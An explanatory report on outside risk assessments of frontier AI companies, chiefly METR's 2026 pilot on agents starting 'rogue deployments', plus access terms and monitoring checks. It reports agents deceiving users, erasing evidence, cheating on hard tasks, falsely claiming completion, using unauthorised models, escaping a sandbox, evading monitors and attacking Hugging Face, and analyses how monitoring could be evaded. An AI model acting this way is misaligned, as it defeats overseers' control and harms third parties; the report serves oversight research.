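# Repeatable third-party risk assessments of frontier AI companies: from private company reports to public industry reports

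## What it means to assess a frontier AI developer from outside

In a third-party risk assessment, an outside organisation judges how much danger a frontier AI developer's systems, and the way the developer handles them, pose to other people. Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessor collects evidence about the developer, much of it confidential, and reports its conclusions to the company, the public or both. The practice most resembles financial audits and product safety tests, but it is much newer, and assessors are still working out its methods.

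The developer knows most about the risk, because it owns the models, the computers they run on and the records of how they behave. The public and governments know far less, and what they know about the technology and its dangers has come mainly from the companies, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* pointed out in November 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons developers withhold relevant information: some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An outside assessor sees some of what the company cannot publish and tells everyone else what follows from it. Some laws now require developers to report on their risks, but in November 2026 an assessor's access still depended on each company's policies, according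 to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has taken outside assessment of frontier AI developers furthest. Donations fund it, and it accepts no payment from developers, though they give it access to models and free use of them, as Scripps News reported. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, and also gives technical help to the European AI Office. Mother Jones reported that critics doubt an organisation that needs Anthropic's cooperation can act as a check on Anthropic. The same complaint applies to any assessor working by invitation.

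"Assessment" is a more modest and, for now, more accurate term for this work than "auditing", which people often use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. This requires claims precise enough to verify and standards to evaluate against. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), doubts that either exists yet for loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developer's intent in ways the developer cannot readily stop. She argues that companies do not make standardised claims about this risk, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control.

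### Four products

Four different things pass under the name of outside scrutiny, and a news report may not make clear which one it is describing.

A pre-release test examines one model shortly before its developer offers it to customers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, describes how such tests fit into company procedure. The company's own staff check whether the model crosses a capability threshold, for instance by giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. If it does, they add safeguards, test how well they work, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An outsider can help at either stage by checking the company's tests, attacking the model with its own methods, or supplying expertise the company lacks.

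In a risk report, a developer argues how large its own risks are. Anthropic's February 2026 report, for example, argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template for these reports. It covers two sources of harm, misbehaving AI and malicious insiders, and asks for evidence on the means, motive and opportunity of each. For misbehaving AI, means covers what the model is able to do. Evidence on motive includes staged tests of whether the model misbehaves when it appears to have the chance. Opportunity covers the model's permissions inside the company and the monitoring it would have to evade.

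In an outside review, a third party checks whether the argument in a risk report holds. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. After Anthropic issued a new report in August, METR revisited the topic in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

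Reviewers' access varies a good deal, so a reader who knows only that METR reviewed a report knows rather little about the review. For that second review, METR had a private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data. By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from Anthropic's internal risk report alone and described their review as relatively lightweight. They also gave Anthropic the right to veto publication, but the company did not use it and redacted nothing.

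An entity-based assessment covers a whole company, including its unreleased models and its internal practices. The assessor chooses the questions, gathers evidence from several places and writes the answers itself. This makes it a producer rather than a reviewer, a distinction that Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood, draws in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*. He also separates generating facts, for example by testing a model for dangerous capabilities, from analysing evidence that someone else supplied, for example by reviewing a risk report. He classes METR's assessment of four companies in early 2026 as both, and he is not convinced that one organisation should do both. The skills differ, and he expects third parties to generate only a small share of the facts that matter, with companies reporting the rest. If he is right, the quality of an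 entity-based assessment depends heavily on what the company hands over and how well the assessor can check it.

The term "entity-based" comes from a debate about regulation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argued that whether frontier AI rules apply should depend more on characteristics of the company, such as spending above a certain amount a year on AI research or computing power, than on the properties of any single model. It also argued that the rules should often concern the company's procedures and activities, though some requirements could still address models. METR applied the idea to deciding what an assessor examines.

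### Why a test before release misses internal use

Internal use is a developer's use of its own AI models in research, engineering and operations, often well before customers get them. METR's January 2025 essay *AI Models Can Be Dangerous Before Public Deployment* argued that the usual safety regime is wrong to focus on public release. Cars are crash-tested and toys are checked for choking hazards before sale because they mainly endanger the buyer. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal its weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. Employees may secretly misuse it. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, may pursue goals that nobody intended, and might sabotage research or copy their own weights to computers outside the company's control. Some of this could happen during training, before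 there is a finished model to test.

The essay also argues that training a model is harder to reverse than deploying it. A company can end the risk from public or internal use by stopping that use, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist. METR compared this with research on dangerous pathogens and with nuclear technology, where society demands strong security long before deployment.

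When METR made this argument, much of it rested on what could happen. By April 2026, Delaney and colleagues could give dates for internal use. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking ability, internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April. Even then, only a small set of cybersecurity partners received it, and Anthropic had no plan to sell it generally, so a test that waited for general release would never have taken place.

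Delaney and colleagues point out that models used inside the company also often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the systems that test other models for safety. A misbehaving agent with that access could corrupt the data or code used to make the next model, and the damage might build up unnoticed. Staff sometimes work with variants that lack the public version's safety filters, so a clean result for the public version does not apply to those variants. Commercial incentives add to the risk, because a company whose model speeds up AI research has a reason to keep it from competitors.

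The most recent evidence supports this. METR spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models responsible were unreleased and completed training between July and October 2026. Employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews. As Mother Jones noted, Anthropic also redacted the most important data behind METR's conclusion, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. There is much less doubt that the models were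 in heavy use before any release.

METR recommended in 2025 that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Earlier testing would close part of the gap, but it would not show which permissions a company gives its agents, who reads the monitoring logs, or what happens after an alarm. These are facts about the company, and they can change without a new model. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, therefore recommends that outsiders with employee-like access examine the monitoring, permissions and security controls of internal agents, as well as the models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Published reports are a poor substitute so far. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), no standard procedure exists for reporting on internally deployed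 models.

### What model-level testing does better

Pre-release tests are still useful because their results arrive when the company must decide whether to release the model and under which safeguards. Someone has to act on a bad result or explain why not. A general finding about a company's monitoring has no such deadline, so managers can more easily put it off.

Testing a model is also narrower than assessing its developer, and usually takes less work. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted checks may be enough for models far from any dangerous threshold. It also suggests that assessors who repeat a company's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Delaney and colleagues report that METR had three weeks of access to GPT-5 before its launch. By comparison, METR's study of a single topic at Anthropic, research acceleration,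 took four researchers 11 weeks.

Capability tests also make developers easier to compare, at least in principle. Buck rates these tests as easy to compare across companies and METR's report on the four developers as very hard to compare, by design. The Frontier Model Forum is less confident about tests because, without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently and the results can't be compared. Both can be right, since results are comparable when one assessor gives several models the same tasks, but not when several assessors each use their own tests. The Forum also represents the companies being assessed, and its report leaves developers to choose when and how deeply to involve outsiders.

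In its 2025 essay, METR said these tests can prevent many harms from outside users, such as cybercrime or the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and described them as likely necessary but insufficient. METR still runs them. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, lists a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol alongside its work on whole companies.

### METR's plan of November 2025

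METR's *Progress Report* (2025), covering September to November, announced a new line of work. METR would partner with AI companies to periodically assess the risk of loss of control at each company "as an entity", and combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. It wanted to determine whether the frontier AI industry in aggregate poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control.

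The evidence was to come from four sources at first: the effects of AI in the real world, capability tests of the most advanced models, extrapolation from trends, and information requested from the companies. Two other METR research programmes would support the work. One develops better predictors of dangerous capabilities. The other measures how well automated monitors catch an AI system secretly doing something other than its assigned task. METR was still raising money for all three and said that each could make good use of about $5 million in 2026.

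The plan grew out of narrower assessments. METR had evaluated GPT-5 before its release and tried to judge whether that model, or models soon to follow, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR said this work gave it the idea of extending risk assessment across the industry. It had also reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by Anthropic's models and assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release.

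The plan is broader than the January 2025 essay because it covers whole companies, but it addresses only one of the essay's three dangers, AI systems that escape their developer's control. A reassuring answer about that danger would not settle whether outsiders could steal the weights or employees could misuse the systems.

METR ran the first round of assessments with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR later called periodic company assessment "much more promising" for risks from misaligned AI than assessing single models at release, though it had designed the method itself and tried it only once.

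A round is one complete run of such an assessment, and each step in it limits the next. First, the assessor and the companies agree on which risks, which models and which period the work will cover. This scope determines what evidence the assessor can ask for, and access determines how much of it they receive. The assessor uses that evidence to write a company report, which is private to one developer and contains findings and tentative recommendations. The parties then agree on what the public may read and what the developer may redact. Next, the assessor combines the company findings into an industry report, whose conclusion can be no firmer than the weakest evidence it relies on. The next round begins some months later, and it can show whether risk has risen or fallen only if the assessor asks similar questions and gets comparable access.

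## The 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI

METR ran its first round in February and March 2026 and published the industry report, *Frontier Risk Report*, on 19 May. The report covers one form of loss of control, the "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR asked whether the agents already working inside the four companies could start one, and whether such a deployment could then survive a serious attempt to find it or shut it down.

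This account relies on METR's progress reports and other people's descriptions of the pilot, and few of these sources are impartial. METR writes its progress reports for donors. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026), which has described the pilot's structure, advised METR on it. The fullest description from outside METR is 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode. The podcast had earlier interviewed Ajeya Cotra, who led the project with her METR colleague Hjalmar Wijk. The episode's presenter, Rob Wiblin, quotes the report at length and is openly enthusiastic about it.

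### From the companies' evidence to a public report

METR and the companies first negotiated what METR could see and on what terms. According to Neal & Leroy, the resulting agreements gave METR technical access to each participant's models, and METR reviewed non-public information about the models' capabilities, alignment and control measures. METR reported in June that the models included each company's most capable internal models, and that the information covered how the companies used them internally. Amazon, another of METR's past partners, did not take part.

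METR got access to unreleased models, but usually not to the companies that built them. GovAI groups METR's testing of internal models with most third-party evaluations, in which outsiders test a model through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to the model. Anthropic gave METR more access than the other developers did. In March 2026, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside the company testing some of the systems it uses to monitor its own agents. GovAI describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, but a limited one, because it was short, involved one person and covered a narrow range of activity. At the other three companies, METR relied much more on what staff told it about their safeguards.

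After the testing, METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report summarising its findings across all four. Neal & Leroy say the public report is more than 300 pages long and describe it as an evidence base for governments, academics, civil society and the industry. Its central argument, on three main questions, takes up about 30 pages near the front, judging by the page references in METR's June progress report.

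Despite its length, the public report left some basic facts unclear. 80,000 Hours noted that METR did not say whether it had tested Claude Mythos Preview, although Anthropic was already using an early version internally by then. METR probably did test it if it had each company's most capable model throughout the period, but readers have to infer this.

### What agents could do

METR organized its evidence around three questions: what internal agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether such attempts could succeed given the company's safeguards. 80,000 Hours calls these means, motive and opportunity, headings that Delaney and colleagues also proposed for developers' own risk reports. A rogue deployment needs all three, so strong evidence that any one was missing would have been reassuring by itself.

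METR judged capabilities using six benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set method of scoring. Four were its own and two came from elsewhere. It added eight open-ended challenge tasks, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also drew on information from the companies about how they used agents, public information about how AI performs in real work, and its own research into how well benchmark scores predict that performance. In some cases, METR treated the absence of evidence for an ability as evidence that agents lacked it, presumably because people would have noticed the ability by now.

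Agents performed unevenly, doing best on tasks where progress is easy to check, such as rewriting an existing program, looking for security flaws or making code run faster. On these tasks, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with the research organisation Epoch AI, requires an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed some of its tasks that would take people weeks.

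The agents did much worse when a task called for strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of how an adversary would respond. 80,000 Hours attributes this to feedback, saying that agents are strong when they can make many small attempts and quickly learn whether each one worked, but make serious errors of judgement when they can't. In one example from the episode, Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four days of internet access and told to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of its four runs. A rogue deployment gives an agent little chance to learn by trial and error, since one bad attempt may alert the company.

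Early in 2026, METR described its expanded task suite for measuring time horizons as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed almost everything in it. (A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate.) In the pilot, according to 80,000 Hours, the most capable models completed almost all of METR's software engineering tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours. Such scores show that agents are good engineers but don't set an upper limit on their ability. METR therefore had to rely more on the open-ended tasks and on evidence from real use to judge what agents could not do, although both are harder to score.

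### Whether they would try

METR looked for "motive", a loose word when applied to software, in what agents had already done and in what their training rewarded. Much of the evidence consisted of incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. There were 44, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some came from public documents such as system cards, the technical reports that developers publish with new models. Companies reported others to METR privately, and the rest were cases of cheating in METR's own tests.

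METR placed the incidents on two scales, overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user had allowed, for example by breaking out of a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain it). Deceptiveness covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal evidence. An incident can rank high on one scale and low on the other, as when an agent openly uses a resource it has no permission to use.

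Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) recounts one case, in which an internal OpenAI model was told to use a particular piece of software but did the job another way and inserted code to erase the evidence. In another case, described by 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, but the account had run out of credit. Claude noted in its reasoning that the scorer checked only the outputs, then searched online for a free AI model and used that instead.

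Cheating was common on METR's hardest tasks. After METR made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Developers usually publish lower figures. 80,000 Hours attributes the gap to difficulty, since models cheat this often only when a task is very hard or impossible. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, for instance, the model falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have completed an impossible programming task. The 80% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often agents cheat on ordinary work, but it may be a better guide to how often they will cheat as companies give them harder assignments.

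METR also considered the incentives that training creates, the companies' own attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and experiments on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment or to propensity benchmarks, which sample how a model tends to behave. A few months earlier, METR had described the difficulty with propensity tests: AI systems typically detect when they are being tested, and behave better when they do. It was still exploring ways around this problem at the time, such as highly realistic simulations, and was unsure whether those would be feasible.

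The incidents avoid part of this difficulty, since they include behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. But the 44 incidents can't be converted into a rate, because the total number of agent runs is unknown, and METR could only count private cases that a company had noticed and chosen to share. A company that watches its agents closely and reports candidly will look worse on such a count than one that does neither.

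METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, sometimes egregious ones, to complete the tasks or appear to have completed them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

80,000 Hours explains that, despite the second finding, an agent could have a reason to start a rogue deployment without any long-term ambition. Agents often work under a limit on computing power, and training rewards them for appearing to succeed. An unauthorised set of machines would give an agent more computing power for its task. The GPT-3.5 case shows the same pattern on a very small scale. The incidents make a rogue deployment of this kind plausible but do not demonstrate it, and this is probably the most speculative step in METR's argument.

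### What stood in the way

METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could fail, although they would have been very hard for current models to defeat.

Permissions were the other main safeguard. 80,000 Hours explains that an agent working for an employee can usually use that employee's normal tools, including those that start jobs on the company's cloud computers, so limits on the employee also limit the agent. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people had to approve any access to model weights, so an agent acting through one employee's account could not obtain them alone. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta. Such differences are one reason it is hard to write a single statement about all four companies.

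### How the answers combine

METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. 80,000 Hours reports that this finding applied to all four companies. METR also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment once the company was actively investigating, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

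"Minimal" here means that an agent could, by 80,000 Hours' account, take roughly as much computing power as its human user had access to, use it to run more agents, and hide this from casual oversight. This required only the engineering skill that the benchmarks had measured, an incentive to obtain more computing power, and an ordinary employee's permissions.

To expand the deployment and keep it running for weeks, an agent would have to make a long series of correct decisions. It would have to understand who or what was watching, maintain its access and avoid leaving suspicious traces. If an investigation began, the records in several systems would all have to fit one innocent explanation. Agents in the pilot made obvious mistakes at such work, such as giving incoherent justifications. The reassuring half of the conclusion thus depends mainly on the agents' limited abilities, because METR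 found that agents were often willing to break rules and that safeguards varied in quality.

This weakness may not last, because companies are trying hard to remove it. Agents that plan better over long periods are more useful to customers and to the companies' own researchers. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months "absent stronger alignment, security, and monitoring" (quoted in Futurism).

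METR told its donors that broad analysis and deep access had let it put a bound on risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. The bound still assumes that the company is investigating or treating the shutdown as a high priority, and METR's conclusion includes no estimate of how likely a company is to notice something that would prompt either response. The conclusion also uses the word "plausibly" without giving a probability. Because it concerns agents running without permission, it does not cover an authorised agent that quietly does its assigned work badly or corrupts data that will go into the next model.

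The conclusion also applied only to agents as they were in February and March, so it was about seven weeks old when METR published it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from the isolated environment of an internal test, found an unauthorised way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Business Standard reports that the attack lasted several days and that hundreds of agents eventually joined. GovAI notes that the models had evaded OpenAI's internal monitoring.

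The incident is consistent with METR's warning, but it does not refute the bound. OpenAI had started these agents for an evaluation, so they were not, at least at the outset, a rogue deployment of the kind METR described. The attack's success also does not show that agents could withstand an investigation directed at them. But hundreds of agents acting together for days is far beyond "minimal", and this happened less than two months after the report came out, so anyone who assumed the May conclusion still held in the summer would have been badly misled.

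### What could carry over to a second round

METR presented the pilot as a demonstration that an assessor can review a company periodically. 80,000 Hours describes a method meant to run every six months and reported in May that METR planned a second round for later in 2026.

Several features of the pilot help make the assessment repeatable. Because METR assessed companies rather than individual models, it could choose its own dates without waiting for a product launch, and it could cover models that might never go on sale. The fixed two-month period produced a dated conclusion that METR can compare with a later one. The three questions can stay the same while the tests used to answer them change, which matters because tests go out of date quickly. A future round could, for example, report both that agents have become better at strategy and that their permissions are tighter. The agreements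 may also help, since the parties to a second round could use them as a template.

The four companies took part voluntarily, and the first run could not show whether they would do so again. 80,000 Hours expected METR to repeat the exercise with any that were willing. If one dropped out, the overall conclusion might change only because that company was no longer included.

One round also could not show that the measurements would detect a change. Where the best models already passed nearly every task, the same tasks cannot measure how much the next models have improved, and METR can use new tasks to compare old and new models only if it runs them on both. The problem remained in November, when METR researchers published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on public models whose full title adds that these capabilities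 "are getting harder to measure".

METR's next large study of a developer, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers only one company and one topic, so it cannot serve as the second assessment in an industry-wide series. METR's access to Anthropic had meanwhile grown since the pilot, when one researcher spent three weeks there. By mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Better access should make the next assessment of Anthropic more reliable but harder to compare with the first, because six people with broad access will probably find problems that one person could have missed in March.

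## Access: how assessors obtain evidence and on what terms

METR tested models from all four companies in its pilot, but tested the monitoring of internal agents at only one. GovAI's paper on embedded assessments offers a way to describe such differences. It lists three channels through which an assessor can gather evidence: the infrastructure on which a developer runs, monitors and restricts its models; the personnel who build and operate those systems; and the company's documents.

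GovAI also proposes that assessors should have the same access as the developer's own risk-assessment staff or, for questions about alignment, its senior alignment researchers. This rule is useful because outsiders can't list in advance everything they will need. But a company can follow the rule and still hide something from the assessor by also hiding it from its own risk staff.

### Infrastructure, staff and documents

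An assessor with access to infrastructure can learn how a safeguard works by trying it. The assessor can use the monitoring software, sandboxes, permission settings and unreleased models, and can follow a suspicious action from the agent that takes it to the employee who should respond to the alert. Such end-to-end tests can expose faults at the boundary between two systems that a review of either one alone would miss. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, it found several previously unidentified vulnerabilities. According to GovAI, METR thought some of them would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

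This channel can also include checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Without them, an assessor can't observe how behaviour changed during training, and the finished model may show no trace of behaviour that appeared earlier. GovAI cites research on OpenAI's o3 in which signs of test awareness in the model's written reasoning rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training.

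Infrastructure is probably the most burdensome channel for a developer to open. Access exposes methods that competitors would like to copy, such as the environments in which a model practises tasks during training, and engineers have to set it up and supervise it. Tests on live systems can also trigger false alerts or disrupt work. GovAI suggests that developers label the assessor's traffic so that staff can filter out the alerts. This saves staff time, but staff who know an alert is a test don't have to decide how to handle it, so the assessor learns less about how they would respond to a real one.

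Readers can overestimate how much a hands-on test covered. METR, for example, examined a subset of Anthropic's monitoring systems, and developers change such systems often. If a company builds a copy of its systems for remote testing, outside testers may be unable to tell whether the copy matches the original.

Staff can explain unwritten practices and say where they think the safeguards are weak. One Anthropic employee told METR that the company's main defence against reward hacks, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, was to strengthen its training environments. Assessors can use answers like this to decide what to ask for next. Demonstrations and meetings also show whether people follow the written procedure.

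Interviews take staff time, and employees may reveal sensitive matters outside the assessment's scope. GovAI notes that psychological, organisational and legal pressures can lead employees to withhold information from reviewers or alter it, and that some may move sensitive discussions to places the assessor can't see. Even a candid employee can be wrong, for instance by describing how a system was designed to work rather than how it works now.

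Documents include incident reports, agent logs, board minutes, internal policies and the company's own safety tests. They let an assessor check whether evidence supports the company's claims. For example, a company may report that its monitors catch nearly all harmful behaviour, while its records show that it tried only weak attacks or left out part of the system. Assessors can also use incident logs to decide which safeguards to test and whom to interview.

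But an accurate document can still give the wrong impression. GovAI describes a reward-seeking Anthropic model, called "Hacker-Opus", that showed a strong propensity to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, so anyone who read only an accurate report of those tests would have been falsely reassured.

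The Frontier Model Forum says a reviewer who examines test methods without running the tests can't catch errors that appear only when they run. Repeating the tests would help, but requires a nearly identical model and full details of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum says these are often difficult to obtain, and that some tests depend on infrastructure the company can't securely share. Preparing documents also costs money, since lawyers and other staff may have to find them, check them for personal data and remove unrelated material.

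### Asking every company the same questions

In the pilot, METR wrote a detailed questionnaire about model capabilities, internal use and monitoring, and all four companies answered it. GovAI reports that the answers contained information missing from public documents.

The questionnaire is the easiest of the pilot's instruments to repeat. An assessor can send the same written questions to every company in each round and compare the answers directly. Hands-on tests have to fit each company's systems, and interviews depend on who takes part. The questionnaire also takes little enough effort that an assessor can use it at a company that refuses deeper access.

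The weakness is that the answers come from the company under assessment. "Do you monitor your internal agents?" would probably get a yes from every frontier developer and show almost nothing. A more useful set of questions about monitoring would ask for quantities, dates and definitions:

- During the last full month, what share of internal agent runs did an automated monitor examine, and which kinds of run did you leave out of the count?
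- How many serious alerts did the monitors raise, and what makes an alert serious?
- How long did it take before a person read each one?
- When did you last test the monitors against agents trying to avoid detection, and who designed the test?

Assessors will need to ask follow-up questions, because companies organise their work differently and some answers will be vague. They should keep these separate from the core questions put to every company, so that a long exchange with one company doesn't make the core answers harder to compare. They should also record refusals. If a company gives a figure in one round and declines in the next, the change is informative, though the reason may only be that its lawyers have become more cautious.

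Some questions become more informative when assessors repeat them. GovAI suggests asking alignment researchers whether they expect current techniques to remain reliable over the next three, six and twelve months. If the assessor returns to the same people six months later, they can check the earlier forecasts against what happened and see how well the company understands its own situation.

The question about reading alerts shows how the channels work together. Suppose a company answers that its monitors examine all agent runs and that a person reads every serious alert within a day. The assessor first asks what "all" covers, because the company might not count internal tests as ordinary use. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

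The assessor then asks for the alert log and calculates the delays from its timestamps. If the typical delay is three hours but a few alerts waited four days, the company's answer was wrong in the cases that matter most. The log can't show whether the monitors missed anything, because it contains only the alerts they raised.

Next, the assessor interviews the people who read the alerts and asks them to go through a recent one. They may explain that the slow cases all arrived at weekends, or that one team receives so many false alarms that it has stopped reading them carefully. Managers may not know this, and it is unlikely to be in a policy document.

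Finally, an assessor with access to infrastructure can check the company's claim about coverage by comparing the full list of agent runs with the list of runs that the monitors examined. The assessor can also test the whole process from action to response by staging a harmless imitation of bad behaviour and timing the response. If the results differ from the company's questionnaire answers, there is a problem either in the safeguard or in the company's knowledge of it.

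Each check replaces the company's general assurance with a measurement that the assessor can repeat. How well a company's answers are supported depends on which checks the assessor was able to make. METR tested the monitoring directly only at Anthropic, so some of the four companies' answers to its questionnaire were much better supported than others.

As with incident counts, the company examined most closely could look the worst. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities. METR's test at Anthropic had a similar result. Two companies are a small sample, but hands-on testing found unknown weaknesses at both, which is reason for some doubt about descriptions of monitoring that no outsider has tested.

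### What limited access did to the OpenAI investigation

METR and Redwood first worked inside OpenAI in July and August 2026, when they investigated how its agents behaved during the Hugging Face attack. The investigation covered one incident, so it was much narrower than a company assessment, but it shows more clearly than the pilot how the terms of access affect what an assessor can conclude.

OpenAI and the investigators initially planned two days onsite. According to GovAI, the onsite work took six days because OpenAI agreed to two more visits after the investigators found limitations in earlier versions of their report. The investigators asked how OpenAI had put together the datasets they were analysing and requested a more complete set of transcripts (records of the agents' reasoning and actions). The extra time, which required OpenAI's consent, gave them more opportunity to resolve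 these problems.

The investigators also could not query the model involved in the incident. They concluded that one of the agents' main motivations was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Transcripts can support a conclusion like that, but with access to the model, the investigators could also have tested it by putting the model in a similar situation, removing the scorer or changing what the agents knew about it, and seeing whether the agents still attacked. Without this test, their account of the agents' motives rests more heavily on interpretation.

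They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, the machine records that can help confirm what actually happened. A transcript is evidence only of what an agent wrote and tried to do, so investigators who can't inspect those records have to rely more on the company's account of events.

The few investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. More access alone would not have solved this, and more transcripts may have made it worse. An access agreement therefore also needs to provide enough time, people and computing power to use the evidence.

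On 28 July, after the attack but before the report on it, METR published its ideas on the access such investigations might require. GovAI's list of what investigators may need includes transcripts, intermediate checkpoints, the environments in which the agents worked and enough computing power to run models. Agreeing on access during an emergency is difficult, so a company and an assessor have good reason to settle it in advance.

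### Terms to settle before the work begins

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised independent evaluators employee-like access, but this doesn't settle most of the practical questions. GovAI recommends a written agreement covering access rights, information security, the assessor's independence and legal protection.

GovAI recommends that the company grant any request for additional relevant information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the assessor. The company therefore has to justify its refusals, whereas an invited assessor would usually have to justify every request. Knowing the reason also helps the assessor judge how serious the gap is. For example, the assessor may be able to work from a sample if the company withholds a training method because competitors could copy it, but probably can't draw a firm conclusion about incidents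 if the company withholds the incident log.

The law can define a regulator's access. The EU's AI Act refers to access through APIs and to "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed a draft rule that would explicitly list model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a provider gives its own employees. The group argued that a specific list would reduce the risk of long legal battles over the European Commission's powers. A private assessor has no such powers, so its agreement with the company has to be at least as precise.

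Assessors need strong information security because companies will not give system access to an assessor that leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (February 2026), published during the pilot, describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model may see its outputs, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

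Much of the policy concerns ordinary slips. Staff can reveal a secret through the name of a calendar event on a meeting-room display, or by confirming that they do not have access to a model, because their silence about other models can then suggest that they do have access to those. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses. It also restricts which programs can run on its computers, monitors logs for signs of intrusion and has its security tested or audited at least once a year. It holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means that an outside auditor examined the design of its controls at one point in time, but not whether they worked over a longer period.

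Confidentiality also limits what the public can learn from assessors. METR tells its staff to base any comment about a developer on public information and, outside official communications, to avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company is close to a certain capability. These rules keep staff from revealing secrets through hints, but they also restrict what some of the people who know most about these companies can say, which makes METR's published reports more important.

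In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that it considered near-misses. In March, during the pilot's evidence gathering, attackers stole an API key for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, and says it increased its security spending afterwards.

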